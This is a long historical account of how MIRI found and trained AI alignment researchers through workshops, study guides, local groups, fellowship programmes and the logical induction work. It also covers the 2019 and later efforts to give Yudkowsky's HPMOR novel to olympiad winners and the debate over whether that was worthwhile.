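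MIRI invited Soares to the first two days of the December workshop and told him he could stay if things went well. He stayed, and helped Fallenstein find a new partial solution to the Löbian obstacle, which they called "Fallenstein's monster". A few weeks later MIRI made him a research associate, an unpaid role, and on 1 April 2014 he started work there full time. When it announced the two hires, MIRI noted that Soares had worked through much of its course list and could contribute in several ways, including writing. In his first year he wrote twelve papers, nine of them as the main author. He became executive director in June 2015.

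Muehlhauser's 2012 plan was to find people with rare mathematical ability and then make them care about AI risk. Soares's motivation came first. He had wanted to save the world for ten years, and learnt the mathematics in four months once he thought it would help. He is only a partial counterexample, since his school had placed him two years ahead in mathematics and few people could study so much while holding a demanding job. He also credited part of his success to having shown "the right people" that he was competent and determined. Even so, MIRI might have missed its future leader if it had looked only at contest results.

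### The study guide

Soares had used a course list by Louie Helm, then at MIRI. Helm and several interns compiled the list, *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers*, from courses at four leading universities, online courses and textbooks. In the comments on the post, a colleague explained why nearly all of it was mathematics. Most of Yudkowsky's open problems were still philosophy, the colleague wrote, but the work ahead was more about turning them into mathematical problems and solving those than about writing programs.

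Late in 2014 Soares replaced Helm's list with a guide, which MIRI promised to update as new lines of research opened up. Helm had included whatever seemed useful, but Soares kept only what a reader needed to follow MIRI's current papers. He advised readers to start with set theory, logic and probability, and then choose a topic such as tiling agents, decision theory, logical uncertainty or corrigibility (how to build an AI system that lets its designers correct it). He also told them not to "grind away for the sake of grinding away" and to switch topics if one bored them.

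Soares also explained how to get a job at MIRI. In the first version of his guide, he wrote that the shortest path was probably to study the material, go to a local group a few times, and then attend one or two MIRI workshops and show an ability to contribute. In a later version, *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, he wrote that new researchers usually either got to know the staff at a workshop or made progress on their own and told MIRI about it. The quickest way to make such progress was to solve an open problem from the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a website MIRI had launched in 2015 for unfinished results. He warned that workshops were often far apart and that the forum could be hard for outsiders to follow.

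Readers noticed that Soares's new *MIRI Research Guide* had no textbook on artificial intelligence. Soares replied in the discussion that it was good to know what current AI systems could do, but that people didn't need to know this to understand MIRI's research. One reader, who said he was trying to build a general AI in his spare time, told Soares that he found MIRI's work "absolutely without value". He argued using an example from the textbook Soares had left out. Suppose a program is looking for a route of six steps and has ten options at each step. It may have to examine a million routes (10^6) if it searches only forwards from the start, but only about 2,000 (2 × 10^3) if it searches from both ends and meets in the middle. The reader thought that MIRI should likewise work backwards from AI systems that people could actually build, as well as forwards from first principles.

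Soares answered by comparing MIRI's work to Claude Shannon's in 1950, when Shannon described how a computer with unlimited time could play perfect chess, decades before a program beat the world champion. He said MIRI was still trying to work out what a safe system would be if computing power were no limit. Another reader objected that Shannon at least knew the rules of chess, whereas someone looking for a perfect way to play every game, including football and tag, would probably have found nothing useful. The reader said MIRI might spend years on a theory of rational choice that practical AI research would show to be the wrong one. Soares accepted that other approaches could make more use of existing AI techniques, but said MIRI had only three researchers and could not try everything. The textbook later went back on the list, and within two years half of MIRI's researchers had turned to machine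 learning.

### Local groups

The local groups in Soares's advice belonged to MIRIx, a programme that MIRI (2014) launched on 29 May 2014. It offered to pay the costs of mathematicians, computer scientists and formal philosophers who organised their own workshops. A workshop could last several days, or it could be a few friends reading MIRI's papers, eating snacks and going out to dinner. A MIRI researcher sometimes attended the first meeting in person or by Skype. According to its page for the programme, MIRI wanted more people to think about AI safety and wanted to find researchers to invite to its main workshops and to hire.

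Sam Eisenstat, who studied pure mathematics at the University of Waterloo, ran one of these meetings on 7 February 2015. According to his *MIRIxUW workshop report* (Eisenstat, 2015), four people came. They looked at three papers on logical uncertainty and decision theory, by Fallenstein, Christiano and Demski, and spent most of the day reading Christiano's and discussing what they found interesting or confusing. They worked out why Christiano had used a Bregman divergence, a measure of how far one set of numbers is from another, in his rule for updating probabilities. One member saw a connection with quantum logic. Eisenstat explained why some ways of assigning probabilities, closely related to one of Fallenstein's, were "dogmatic", meaning roughly that they can rule out a statement nobody has disproved.

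Eisenstat concluded that people who wanted to do this work most needed to learn first-order logic, the standard language for formal mathematics, and he offered to give lectures on it. Three months later he was a guest at a MIRI workshop in Berkeley, and in 2017 MIRI hired him. MIRI had hoped the groups would bring in researchers this way, but Eisenstat already knew the subject well enough to teach it, so the group may have reflected his interest more than it caused it.

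A group in Los Angeles went further and wrote a research paper, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*. MIRI lists six authors, including Scott Garrabrant, a doctoral student at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and Demski. Another author, Evan Lloyd, presented it at a conference on artificial general intelligence in 2016, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *MIRI August 2016 Newsletter* (2016). Garrabrant, Demski and Lloyd had all attended MIRI workshops by then.

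MIRI's page eventually listed fifteen groups in ten countries, including Australia, Croatia, Israel and Japan. Waterloo was no longer on the list. MIRI had discontinued the programme as of 2024, according to the title of a later version of the page.

### The introductory workshops of 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico that brought leading AI researchers together with people worried about AI risk. MIRI expected the conference to create interest and prepared for newcomers. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) describes six summer workshops intended to introduce researchers to open problems in alignment. Each lasted three days and took place in Berkeley.

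| Dates in 2015 | Topic | Guests |
|---|---|---|
| 4–6 May | Decision theory | 5 |
| 29–31 May | Logical uncertainty | 7 |
| 12–14 June | Decision theory | 7 |
| 26–28 June | Vingean reflection | 7 |
| 7–9 August | Logical uncertainty | 7 |
| 28–30 August | Decision theory | 7 |

Vingean reflection, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is the study of how a program can trust a smarter program whose actions it cannot predict in detail. The Löbian obstacle is one of the field's main problems.

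Yudkowsky, Soares, Fallenstein and Patrick LaVictoire, who had joined the staff in March, came to all six workshops. MIRI's rosters list 40 different guests, at least five of whom had been to a workshop in 2013. They were a more varied group than the 2013 guests and included the philosopher Preston Greene from Singapore, the physicist Jess Riedel from the Perimeter Institute in Canada, programmers from Google and Ericsson, a member of the Israel Defense Forces, and George Hotz, who was then at the AI company Vicarious and was famous for unlocking the first iPhone.

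Each workshop began with a discussion of open problems in one area and went on to small projects, which participants continued afterwards and described on the forum. MIRI did not expect newcomers to solve anything large in three days. The series took up 120 days of guests' time, compared with about 500 for the seven workshops of 2012–14, but brought in slightly more guests. Three of the 40 guests later joined MIRI's research staff: Garrabrant, Eisenstat and Demski.

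MIRI's *July 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced a three-year, $250,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute to fund three workshops and several researcher-years of work on technical problems.

### The Summer Fellows Program

That July, CFAR also ran the three-week MIRI Summer Fellows Program for MIRI. The organisers came up with it at short notice and at first made it conditional on finding at least fourteen good participants. When a reader of the announcement pointed out that most people would already have made summer plans, the organisers agreed but preferred not to wait a year.

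They also explained why they could not have run it in 2014. AI risk had since become a more respectable subject, and strong mathematicians who would have been hard to interest a year earlier were now applying. CFAR, which wanted its workshops to appeal to a wide public, could now teach a course on AI risk without harming its reputation.

The programme was free for invited participants, and people who could not afford the journey could apply for help with travel costs. Applicants had an interview. The organisers looked for mathematical aptitude and knowledge but set no formal requirements. They expected participants to teach each other, because some would know more mathematics and others would already have attended CFAR's courses.

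CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019* (2019) describes the teaching in a later year. Participants learnt CFAR's reasoning techniques and got an overview of MIRI's approach to AI safety, then spent several days working on open questions with MIRI's staff. CFAR wanted them to understand in detail how human thinking works so that they could allow for their own biases. Muehlhauser had wanted to give mathematicians this training in rationality in 2012, and the programme combined it with research.

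MIRI and CFAR ran the programme every summer from 2015 to 2019, and for a time called it the AI Summer Fellows Program. MIRI advertised the fifth for 9 to 24 August 2019. The 2018 announcement, *AI Summer Fellows Program*, described a two-week programme in which each participant would join 20 to 24 others, although the dates, 27 June to 14 July, covered eighteen days.

The clearest success came in the first year. MIRI's *Final fundraiser day* (2015) called Garrabrant one of the most impressive people at the programme and announced that he would join the staff after finishing his doctorate. It is hard to say how much the programme contributed to his hiring. Three weeks with MIRI's staff probably helped them judge him, but he had already attended the introductory workshop in May, worked with the Los Angeles group, and posted a steady stream of results on the forum.

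CFAR's ordinary workshops for adults are even harder to assess as a way of finding researchers. They introduced people to the same circle, and the fellows programme used material from them. Andrew Critch, one of CFAR's founders, became a MIRI researcher in September 2015, but he had attended MIRI's workshops since 2013. Neither organisation seems to have published a count of researchers who first came through a CFAR workshop. Funders nonetheless kept supporting both. The largest of the 21 grants listed in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) was $150,000 for CFAR, three times the amount for MIRI. Both grants were unrestricted.

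### From the guest list to the staff list

The table lists eight people who went from a first workshop to MIRI's research staff, based on MIRI's rosters and staff announcements. The April 2013 roster is misprinted, so the three people who first came that month are listed with the affiliations MIRI gave for their next workshop.

| Researcher | First workshop | Affiliation then | Joined the staff | First listed as MIRI at a workshop |
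|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benya Fallenstein | April 2013 | Bristol University | March 2014 | May 2015 |
| Patrick LaVictoire | April 2013 | Quixey | March 2015 | May 2015 |
| Andrew Critch | April 2013 | UC Berkeley | September 2015 | November 2016 |
| Abram Demski | July 2013 | University of Southern California | 2017 | November 2017 |
| Nate Soares | December 2013 | Google | April 2014 | May 2015 |
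| Scott Garrabrant | May 2015 | UCLA | December 2015 | October 2016 |
| Sam Eisenstat | May 2015 | Twitter | April 2017 | November 2017 |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | November 2016 | UC Berkeley | 2017 | November 2017 |

The time between a first workshop and a job at MIRI ranged from four months for Soares to about four years for Demski. Most of these researchers kept working with MIRI in between. Benson-Tilsen had written about decision theory for MIRI before he first appeared on a workshop roster.

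Marcello Herreshoff, one of the four people at the first workshop in November 2012, also joined MIRI in April 2017, after five years at Google. Including him, at least eight of the roughly 70 guests who came between November 2012 and August 2015 became MIRI researchers. This count excludes Mihály Bárász, another guest. MIRI announced in August 2015 that he would join that autumn, but he postponed his start until 2016, and no later roster lists him as staff.

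Some researchers joined MIRI without first attending a workshop as guests. Jessica Taylor, who had a master's degree in computer science from Stanford, had worked with MIRI in her spare time for months before she joined in August 2015. She first appears on the workshop rosters as a member of staff. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) lists Jesse Liptrap and Nick Tarleton among that year's research hires, and neither appears on the rosters.

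Contest results played a small part in how MIRI introduced these people. It told donors that Bárász had a perfect score from the IMO, and MIRI (2017) mentioned Herreshoff's two honourable mentions in the Putnam. LaVictoire, Critch and Garrabrant had, or were about to have, doctorates in mathematics. But for nearly everyone, MIRI emphasised what the person had already done on MIRI's own problems. This makes sense for a small group with its own research questions. In its review of 2017, MIRI explained that it had previously needed people whose taste in research was extremely close to that of its staff. The staff can judge this better than a contest can by working with someone for a few days or, better, by following their results for a year or two.

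In its *September 2015 Newsletter*, MIRI credited the hiring of Bárász and Garrabrant to the summer workshops and to a fundraiser in which 258 donors gave $629,123.

### Logical induction

In August 2016 MIRI promised news of a breakthrough in logical uncertainty that built on Garrabrant's earlier results. *Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Taylor, appeared the next month.

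Garrabrant's earlier paper with the Los Angeles group had dealt with one part of the problem. Suppose a sentence states that some number, too large for anyone to compute, begins with the digit 1. The number has a definite first digit, so the sentence is already true or false. But under Benford's law, a share of log₁₀ 2, or about 30.1 per cent, of numbers spread over many orders of magnitude begin with 1, so a person who knows nothing else about the number should give the sentence a probability of 0.301 until somebody finds a proof. The group described an algorithm whose estimates for a series of such sentences approach this value. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) also lists *Inductive Coherence*, a paper on how to keep probabilities for related sentences consistent with each other. The new method could both make such estimates and keep them consistent.

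The five researchers imagined a market in mathematical statements. It has these parts:

- A theorem prover works through the consequences of a formal system such as Peano Arithmetic. Each day it adds to its list of proved sentences, and every theorem appears eventually.
- Each day the market sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence. A share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false, so a price of 0.3 amounts to a probability of 30 per cent.
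- A trader is a program that buys and sells shares at these prices. It has to be efficient, which means that its running time on day n is at most some fixed power of n, such as n³. It can also look at the prices before it trades, but a tiny change in price may only cause a tiny change in its orders.

On any given day, many sentences have not yet been proved or disproved, so nobody can say exactly how much a trader's shares are worth. But one can calculate the total value of the trader's shares and cash for each way of marking sentences true or false that fits the theorem prover's results so far and the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if these totals never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit over time. Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits them.

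As an example, suppose a simple program prints one new sentence a day. All of the sentences are theorems, but the theorem prover takes longer and longer to reach each one. Suppose also that the market keeps pricing the newest sentence at 0.60. A trader can then do the following:

1. It buys one share for 0.60. The theorem prover hasn't reached the sentence yet, so in the worst case the trader has lost 0.60.
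2. It waits until the theorem prover proves the sentence. The share is now worth 1, and the trader has gained 0.40.
3. It buys one share in that day's sentence for 0.60. In the worst case it is now down by only 0.20 overall.
4. It keeps repeating steps 2 and 3. After 100 proofs it has gained 40, and after 1,000 it has gained 400.

The trader never risks more than 0.60 and its gains have no limit, so these prices fail the criterion. A price of 0.99 would also fail, since the trader would still gain 0.01 each time. The price of each day's sentence on the day it comes out must therefore approach 1, even if the proof won't arrive for a million days. A system that satisfies the criterion, called a logical inductor, learns to recognise a pattern among theorems long before it can prove them. For the same reason, if no efficient trader can distinguish a series of sentences from tosses of a coin that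 comes up "true" 30.1 per cent of the time, the prices approach 0.301. Demski's method, the best MIRI had in 2013, did not learn from patterns in this way.

The criterion also implies that the price of a sentence cannot approach 0 unless the theorem prover can disprove the sentence. If the price did approach 0, a trader could buy one share when it fell to 1/2, another at 1/4, another at 1/8, and so on, spending at most 1 in total. Since the sentence might still be true, each share might be worth 1, and the trader would exploit the market by owning more and more of them. The same argument applied to the sentence's negation shows that a price cannot approach 1 unless the sentence has a proof. Logical inductors are therefore not dogmatic in the sense that Eisenstat had discussed at Waterloo.

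This also explains how logical induction handles the July 2013 result about Π1 and Π2 statements. A logical inductor doesn't become certain of every true Π1 statement. If it uses Peano Arithmetic, for example, it never becomes certain that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, because the system can't prove this. But it does assign a probability that approaches 1, as n grows, to the claim that no proof of up to n symbols leads to a contradiction.

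The researchers also gave an algorithm that satisfies the criterion. Each day it simulates a growing list of traders, limits how much each may lose, and adds up their orders as if they came from a single firm. It then looks for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, and the rule that orders must change smoothly with prices is there so that the theorem applies. The November 2012 workshop had also used a fixed-point theorem, but no program could compute the resulting probability function. This time an approximation is enough, so a program can find the prices.

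The program is far too slow to use. Its guarantees also cover only the long run and put no limit on how many days the market needs before its prices are any good. They don't cover how an agent should act on the prices either. Soares was pleased anyway. About a year earlier he had listed five large open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. He now counted logical induction as serious progress on two, "maybe three". He was judging his own organisation's work, and Open Philanthropy's outside advisers had been less impressed by the papers MIRI sent them shortly before.

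### The machine-learning workshops

While Garrabrant and his colleagues finished this work, MIRI began another kind of research. In 2016 its staff published *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a list of problems in making future versions of existing AI techniques safe. The new programme took up an objection that readers had made to the study guide in 2014. Half the research team moved to this programme, which Taylor led, and the other half stayed with agent foundations.

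MIRI had already begun to invite a different group of people. In April 2016 it held a workshop on self-reference and computer-checked proof, whose eight participants included Daniel Selsam, then at Stanford, who later worked on the olympiad program. From late May to mid-June it held a lecture series on robust AI, with four workshops on making AI systems transparent, tolerant of errors, able to follow people's preferences, and well behaved around other agents. Each workshop had fourteen to twenty participants, from institutions such as Google, IBM, Oxford and the University of Montreal.

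Three smaller workshops on machine learning and AI safety followed in Berkeley, in August, October and December 2016. MIRI wanted guests with a background in machine learning. Fourteen came, including Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Daniel Filan from UC Berkeley, Victoria Krakovna from Harvard, Moshe Looks and William Saunders from Google, and Anand Srinivasan from AlphaSheets, the company that former SPARC students had founded. Seven of them, including Krakovna, had been to an earlier MIRI workshop, so the change of subject brought in seven new people and gave MIRI something else to discuss with the others.

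Participants at these workshops looked for problems that would matter for very capable AI and that they could also model in the learning systems of the day, whereas the earlier workshops had mostly dealt with ideal reasoners that had unlimited time. Several topics concerned Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once people or programs try hard to maximise it. One response was quantilisation, an idea of Taylor's, in which a system chooses at random from, say, the best-scoring tenth of the actions a person might take, instead of taking the one with the highest score. Any single action is then at most ten times as likely as it would be for a person. If a person would accidentally take some disastrous action once in a million times, the system will take it at most once in 100,000 times. A system that simply maximised its score might take that action every time if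 a scoring error made it look best.

In December the participants compared quantilisation with regularisation, the standard technique of penalising a learning system for extreme or complicated solutions. They also discussed conservative concepts. With these, a system that had learnt what a chair is from examples would build only things very like those examples. Topics at the August workshop included measures of a plan's side effects and ways for a system to learn models of the world that people could understand.

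The fourth workshop in the series took place on 1–2 April 2017, partly funded by the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Its guests are unknown because MIRI's summary page repeats the names from a November workshop. A week earlier, MIRI had held a weekend on agent foundations for people with technical backgrounds who had not worked with it much before. MIRI thus kept recruiting for both programmes.

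Taylor and LaVictoire, two of the main people in the machine-learning programme, left in the middle of 2017, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of *MIRI's July 2017 Newsletter* (2017). Both had been at all three workshops of 2016. In the same months Herreshoff, Eisenstat, Benson-Tilsen and Demski, who had all worked on logic or decision theory, joined as full-time researchers, and MIRI said that its priorities had shifted somewhat as a result. In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), its senior staff said they now thought general AI would probably arrive sooner than they had expected, so the shift did not reflect a belief that there was plenty of time for theory.

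In November 2017 ten people met in Berkeley to compare MIRI's agent foundations with Christiano's approach to alignment. Benson-Tilsen, Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant came from MIRI. Christiano was by then at OpenAI, Critch was at UC Berkeley, and Taylor was working independently.

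## Giving a Harry Potter fan fiction to olympiad medalists, 2019–2026

MIRI's workshops and fellows programme reached a few dozen people a year, and the summer camps took about thirty students each, but a book could reach far more. In early 2019 Mikhail Yagudin, acting for a group called EA Russia, asked for $28,000 to give HPMOR, Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, to about 650 students at two mathematics olympiads. Another Russian, Mikhail Samin, had already raised money to print the novel in Russian, and from December 2022 his group sent copies to winners of olympiads in several subjects. Neither project belonged to MIRI or CFAR, and people often confuse the two projects. No effective altruist fund paid for Yagudin's books, though many people believe one did.

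### The 2019 proposal and who paid for it

Yagudin applied to the Long-Term Future Fund for a grant to give the novel to about 200 students at EGMO 2019 in Kyiv and about 450 at IMO 2020 in St Petersburg. The fund's managers recommend grants to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and at the time its parent body, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), had to approve each recommendation. The organisers of both contests had agreed orally to hand out the books as prizes if he found a sponsor. He had also asked CFAR about a leaflet on rationality and effective altruism to go with them.

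The budget works out to $43 a set. Yagudin called this an upper limit because he didn't yet know what printing on demand would cost. He later expected to pay $34 to $40 for each four-volume hardback EGMO set, and less for each IMO set because the order would be larger.

The fund wrote in its summary that the books were for "winners", which according to a later note meant everyone who got far enough to take part. The figure of 450 doesn't fit either description, since recent IMOs have had about 600 contestants and about 300 medallists.

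The fund's managers recommended the grant, but the fund never paid it. A private donor, whom the fund did not name, decided to pay for the books before CEA had reached a decision. The managers' first public list of recommendations included the books and totaled $923,150, while the final list of grants totaled $875,150. The $48,000 difference consists of Yagudin's $28,000 and a $20,000 grant for a former CFAR instructor that CEA did not approve. Anyone who saw only the first list could easily conclude that the fund had paid for the books, and critics still made this mistake in 2025.

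It is less clear what the students received. EGMO met in April 2019, a few weeks after the fund's payout date of 21 March, and Yagudin said he had no time to test different versions of the gift. He had a donor and willing organisers, so he probably went ahead, but neither he nor the fund seems to have published a count of the books.

The IMO giveaway cannot have gone as planned. Because of the pandemic, the organisers postponed the contest from July to September 2020, and contestants sat it in their own countries. Yagudin's group could not hand out several hundred heavy sets of books in St Petersburg, and posting them would have been expensive. Samin has put the cost of sending a Russian copy abroad at $40 to $100, at least as much as Yagudin's sets cost to print. Samin also wrote that the IMO "was cancelled", which is not quite right, and that the group should therefore have returned most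 of the money. If 200 EGMO sets cost at most $40 each, about $20,000 would have remained. Nobody involved seems to have said publicly what happened to it.

### Does the book change its readers?

Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who wrote the case for the grant, ran Less Wrong and was technically a CFAR employee because CFAR handled some of the site's administration. He divided his argument into three questions: what reading the novel does to people, whether olympiad students are good people to give it to, and whether Yagudin's team could carry out the plan. He then defended his answers at length against critics on the EA Forum.

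On the first question, he wrote that many of the leading people in his community had joined after feeling a deep connection to the novel and credited it with much of their approach to the long-term future. They included some of that round's grant recipients and some of the fund's managers.

Habryka also had a theory of why the book worked. Readers follow a character's thoughts as he forms a hypothesis, makes a prediction and drops the hypothesis when the prediction fails. The plot depends on real results about errors of judgement, genetics and probability, so readers learn them to understand the story. Yudkowsky wrote the book so that readers could work out the ending in advance, and many tried. Habryka thought this taught them to treat the world as something they could understand. Several characters care a great deal about humanity's future and act on that concern.

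One critic replied that the grant felt right to its supporters but had no evidence behind it, and that newcomers who saw it would doubt the whole movement. Habryka answered that a grantmaker should fund whatever seems most effective, including projects that are hard to justify to outsiders, and then explain the reasons as fully as possible. He had written more about this grant than about nearly any other that round.

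That is a fair defence of taking risks with donations, but Habryka was describing people who had already joined. Judging a giveaway requires knowing what share of readers go on to join because of the book. He believed that hundreds of thousands of people had read it. If 300,000 had, and 300 of them went on to work on long-term risks because of it, that would be one reader in 1,000. At $43 a set, a giveaway would then cost $43,000 for each career it changed, even if every recipient read to the end, and the 650 sets would change 0.65 careers on average. If olympiad students were ten times as likely to respond, the cost would be $4,300 per career and the sets would change six or seven careers.

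The figure of 300 is invented, and nobody in the discussion offered a real one. But the calculation may explain why both sides were so sure. Few donors in this field would object to paying $4,300 for a capable new researcher, but at $43,000 per career, the gift would be an ordinary recruitment expense with a very uncertain return.

### Why this book?

The same critic asked why anyone would choose a novel that says little about effective altruism. *The Life You Can Save*, *Doing Good Better* and *80,000 Hours* all cover the subject directly and cost much less. A link to the philosopher Peter Singer's talk on effective altruism would cost nothing.

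Yagudin accepted that the novel was less direct, and hoped that the leaflet and the camps, SPARC and ESPR, would make up for it. But he didn't think the organisers would have accepted the other books as prizes. Some organisers had read and liked HPMOR, which was a large part of why they had agreed to hand out anything. Habryka added that students would see the other books as an attempt to recruit them.

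This reply is convincing about what the organisers would accept. It also changes the purpose of the grant. If the aim was to get olympiad students to work on long-term problems, the novel was an indirect way to do it, and its supporters were relying on the camps for the next step. Habryka said that wasn't the main aim, and that he cared more about helping students think well about the long-term future than about whether they joined a community. On that view, the critic should have compared the book with other ways of teaching people to reason.

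The critic also objected to that aim, arguing that olympiad winners need lessons in reasoning less than anyone and surely know Bayes's rule already. A supporter of the grant replied that many fellow students at Oxford could do difficult calculations but couldn't apply the mathematics to a practical problem or explain what they had done. Habryka said he had seen the same gap at SPARC events, where instructors tried to teach olympiad students such skills.

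Solving contest problems and judging uncertain questions about the world are probably different skills, as the supporters said, but that doesn't mean a novel can teach the second. Nobody has measured whether even SPARC's classes teach it.

Several people who liked the idea worried about the size of the gift, since the novel runs to about 2,000 pages. One commenter estimated that a set would weigh about two kilograms and thought it would be a nuisance for someone who hadn't asked for it. Another pointed out that CFAR gave people at its workshops a booklet of the first 17 chapters, and they could read the rest online for free. A third suggested printing six shorter volumes instead of four, giving students only the first few and offering to send the rest on request.

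Habryka preferred the full set. He thought that one thin volume wouldn't feel like a prize, and that more students would give up if they had to write to someone for the next part than if they received a long book. He had lent his own printed copy to at least five people and thought perhaps one of them would have read the novel from a link. The booklets had worked less well for him. He admitted the choice was close. Yagudin said he would consider the suggestions for the IMO, which was still more than a year away, but he never got the chance to compare them.

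### Could the team deliver?

Habryka called this the weakest part of his argument. He didn't know Yagudin, and nobody had strongly recommended him or his team. He relied instead on his understanding that Yagudin was coordinating with SPARC, which also gave out books like HPMOR, and with the people behind the successful Russian printing of the novel. He also thought little could go wrong.

Samin, who led the Russian printing, denies any coordination. He says he learnt of the grant only in 2019 and was surprised by it. Habryka may have misunderstood the application, or someone else in Samin's circle may have talked to Yagudin. Either way, one of the two reasons for trusting the team was probably mistaken, and Habryka hadn't confirmed it with Samin. The mistake cost the fund nothing because a donor paid for the books.

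### What olympiad medallists go on to achieve

Habryka thought that mathematics olympiads select strongly for intelligence and weakly for conscientiousness and creativity, and that contestants are young enough to change their plans, since many have not yet chosen a university. He had found the students at SPARC events ambitious, altruistic and helpful to each other, and took this as some evidence about olympiad students in general. That inference is doubtful because SPARC selects its students.

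When a commenter asked why he preferred mathematics to science or engineering, Habryka said that the mathematics olympiads attract the strongest students, that their skills are more useful for the technical problems of AI alignment, and that SPARC and ESPR already existed for students who wanted to know more. Yagudin's group had asked about giving books at other contests, but Habryka wanted to see how this giveaway turned out first.

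Another commenter cited good evidence for part of this. In *Invisible Geniuses* (2018), the economists Agarwal and Gaule found that IMO gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people with doctorates from the ten best American mathematics departments. The Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, goes to at most four people every four years, so the estimate depends on a small number of winners, but a factor of fifty is too large to be an accident.

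Later research covers the international olympiads in science as well as mathematics, which together bring in about 1,000 leading school students. Its main findings are:

- Former medallists make up 5 per cent of the winners of major science prizes, and 13 per cent of the winners of prizes in mathematics.
- They are ten times as likely to win such a prize as people who took their first degree at one of the world's ten best universities.
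- About one IMO gold medallist in 50 wins a major prize, which is 40 times the rate for MIT undergraduates.
- More than half of the 500 best olympiad performers earn a doctorate.

These numbers support using contests to find future scientists, which Muehlhauser had argued for in 2012 with much less evidence. But contests miss many of them, since people without an olympiad medal win 87 per cent of the mathematics prizes. The comparison with MIT probably exaggerates the difference in ability, because many MIT students never want to do research, whereas teenagers who spend years on olympiad problems often do.

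The results for gold medallists also don't apply to everyone who would have received a book. About one IMO contestant in twelve wins gold, so 450 typical contestants would include about 38 gold medallists. At a rate of one in 50, we would expect fewer than one of them to win a major prize, and there might be one more among the silver and bronze medallists. The giveaway would have reached many able people and perhaps one or two of the rare people its supporters had most in mind.

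Winners of national contests are a larger and more varied group. In Russia, universities admit some olympiad winners without an entrance examination. *Методист разобрал популярные заблуждения об олимпиадах*, an article about olympiad myths in the regional newspaper Подмосковье сегодня, reports figures from the Higher School of Economics, a leading Moscow university. Within three years, its computer science faculty had expelled 26 per cent of the olympiad entrants who began in 2018, against 10 per cent of those admitted by examination. The article attributes this to the first year covering material the olympiad students already know, so that they relax, miss classes and fall behind. The figures cover one year's intake at one faculty, and few of these students can have been IMO medallists. Still, the evidence about gold medallists doesn't extend to everyone with an olympiad prize, and most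 of the people who later received Samin's books were in this wider group.

None of this research is about alignment, and it cannot show whether a gift changes what a medallist does. Many people already compete for the attention of a student with a gold medal and a place at a good university.

### The Russian printing

Ordinary readers first funded Samin's project, giving 11 million rubles to print a Russian translation of the novel. This was a record for Russian crowdfunding, according to prog.world's *We give the book "Harry Potter and the Methods of Rational Thinking"*, an English version of the group's announcement. Samin, who now runs two small nonprofits concerned with AI safety and governance, says the group printed 21,000 three-volume copies. That is about 520 rubles a copy, or roughly $8 at the exchange rate of early 2019, a fifth of Yagudin's estimate for a set printed on demand.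 Copyright prevented the group from selling the books.

About 11,000 copies went to the campaign's backers. The group had promised other copies to olympiad winners and started sending them in December 2022. School and university students who met the criteria could request the books through a short form, and a courier would deliver them within a few days. The announcement quoted recommendations from a well-known science writer, a coach of Moscow's mathematics team, a machine-learning professor and a literary critic. Winners in mathematics and computing could also get a Russian edition of *Human Compatible*, a book on AI alignment by Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley. Some recipients also received *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk.

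Samin had meant to wait until he could include a translation of *80,000 Hours*, a guide to choosing a career that does good. He decided not to wait because a new Russian law had banned many mentions of LGBTQ people in books. He wasn't sure whether the law would affect HPMOR, and wanted to give away as many copies as he could while it was clearly legal. The translated guide came out only online.

| Date | Copies sent to olympiad winners | Copies sent to libraries | Copies left |
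|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2022–23 | 400 | – | 8,000–9,000 |
| August 2024 | 1,400 | over 1,000 | over 7,000 |
| January 2025 | about 1,500 | 2,126 | about 6,000 |

After the campaign's money ran out, the group spent about 2.2 million rubles of its own on delivery and extra books. Each delivery cost about $5 on average. By 2025 the group had few good uses left for the remaining copies. Readers of Samin's posts suggested hotels, chess tournaments and prizes for essay competitions. A volunteer had already written a small computer security puzzle for students who reached the final of the national cybersecurity olympiad without winning, and the group sent books to those who solved it.

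Samin's recipients had asked for the book, whereas Yagudin's would have received it without asking. Some of Samin's had already read it online and wanted a printed copy, and most had seen the endorsements. Giving the book to people who requested it avoided burdening anyone with an unwanted two-kilogram gift, but many copies went to people whom the novel had already influenced or who would probably have read it anyway.

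### "No one has the ball"

Samin complained in *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners* (January 2025) that nobody had followed up. His group had contact details for about 1,500 students and former students who had won international or Russian olympiads in mathematics, computer science, physics, biology or chemistry. More than 60, about 4 per cent, had medals from the IMO or the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the programming equivalent. He had no time to write to them, and other Russian-speaking effective altruists were also busy. The only message anyone had sent advertised the Atlas Fellowship, a scholarship programme for talented teenagers, to some of those still at school, and "a couple of them became fellows".

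He thought that someone who understood the risks from AI and spoke Russian should go through the IMO and IOI medallists one by one, send the promising ones a short summary of the problem and offer them a call. He believed this would be a slightly better use of most such people's time than the technical alignment research they would otherwise do. At an hour for each of 60 medallists, the work would have taken less than two working weeks, far less time than MIRI spent on a single workshop in 2013.

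One reader thought the project was the result of the 2019 grant and criticised Samin for accepting $28,000 and then ignoring the recipients. Samin replied that he had nothing to do with that grant and that no effective altruist money had paid for his books. Two IMO medallists who commented disagreed about the plan. One saw no value in giving the novel to potential alignment researchers and doubted that science olympiad medallists were a very useful audience. The other, who had become interested in AI safety partly through reading HPMOR ten years earlier, called the plan extremely reasonable.

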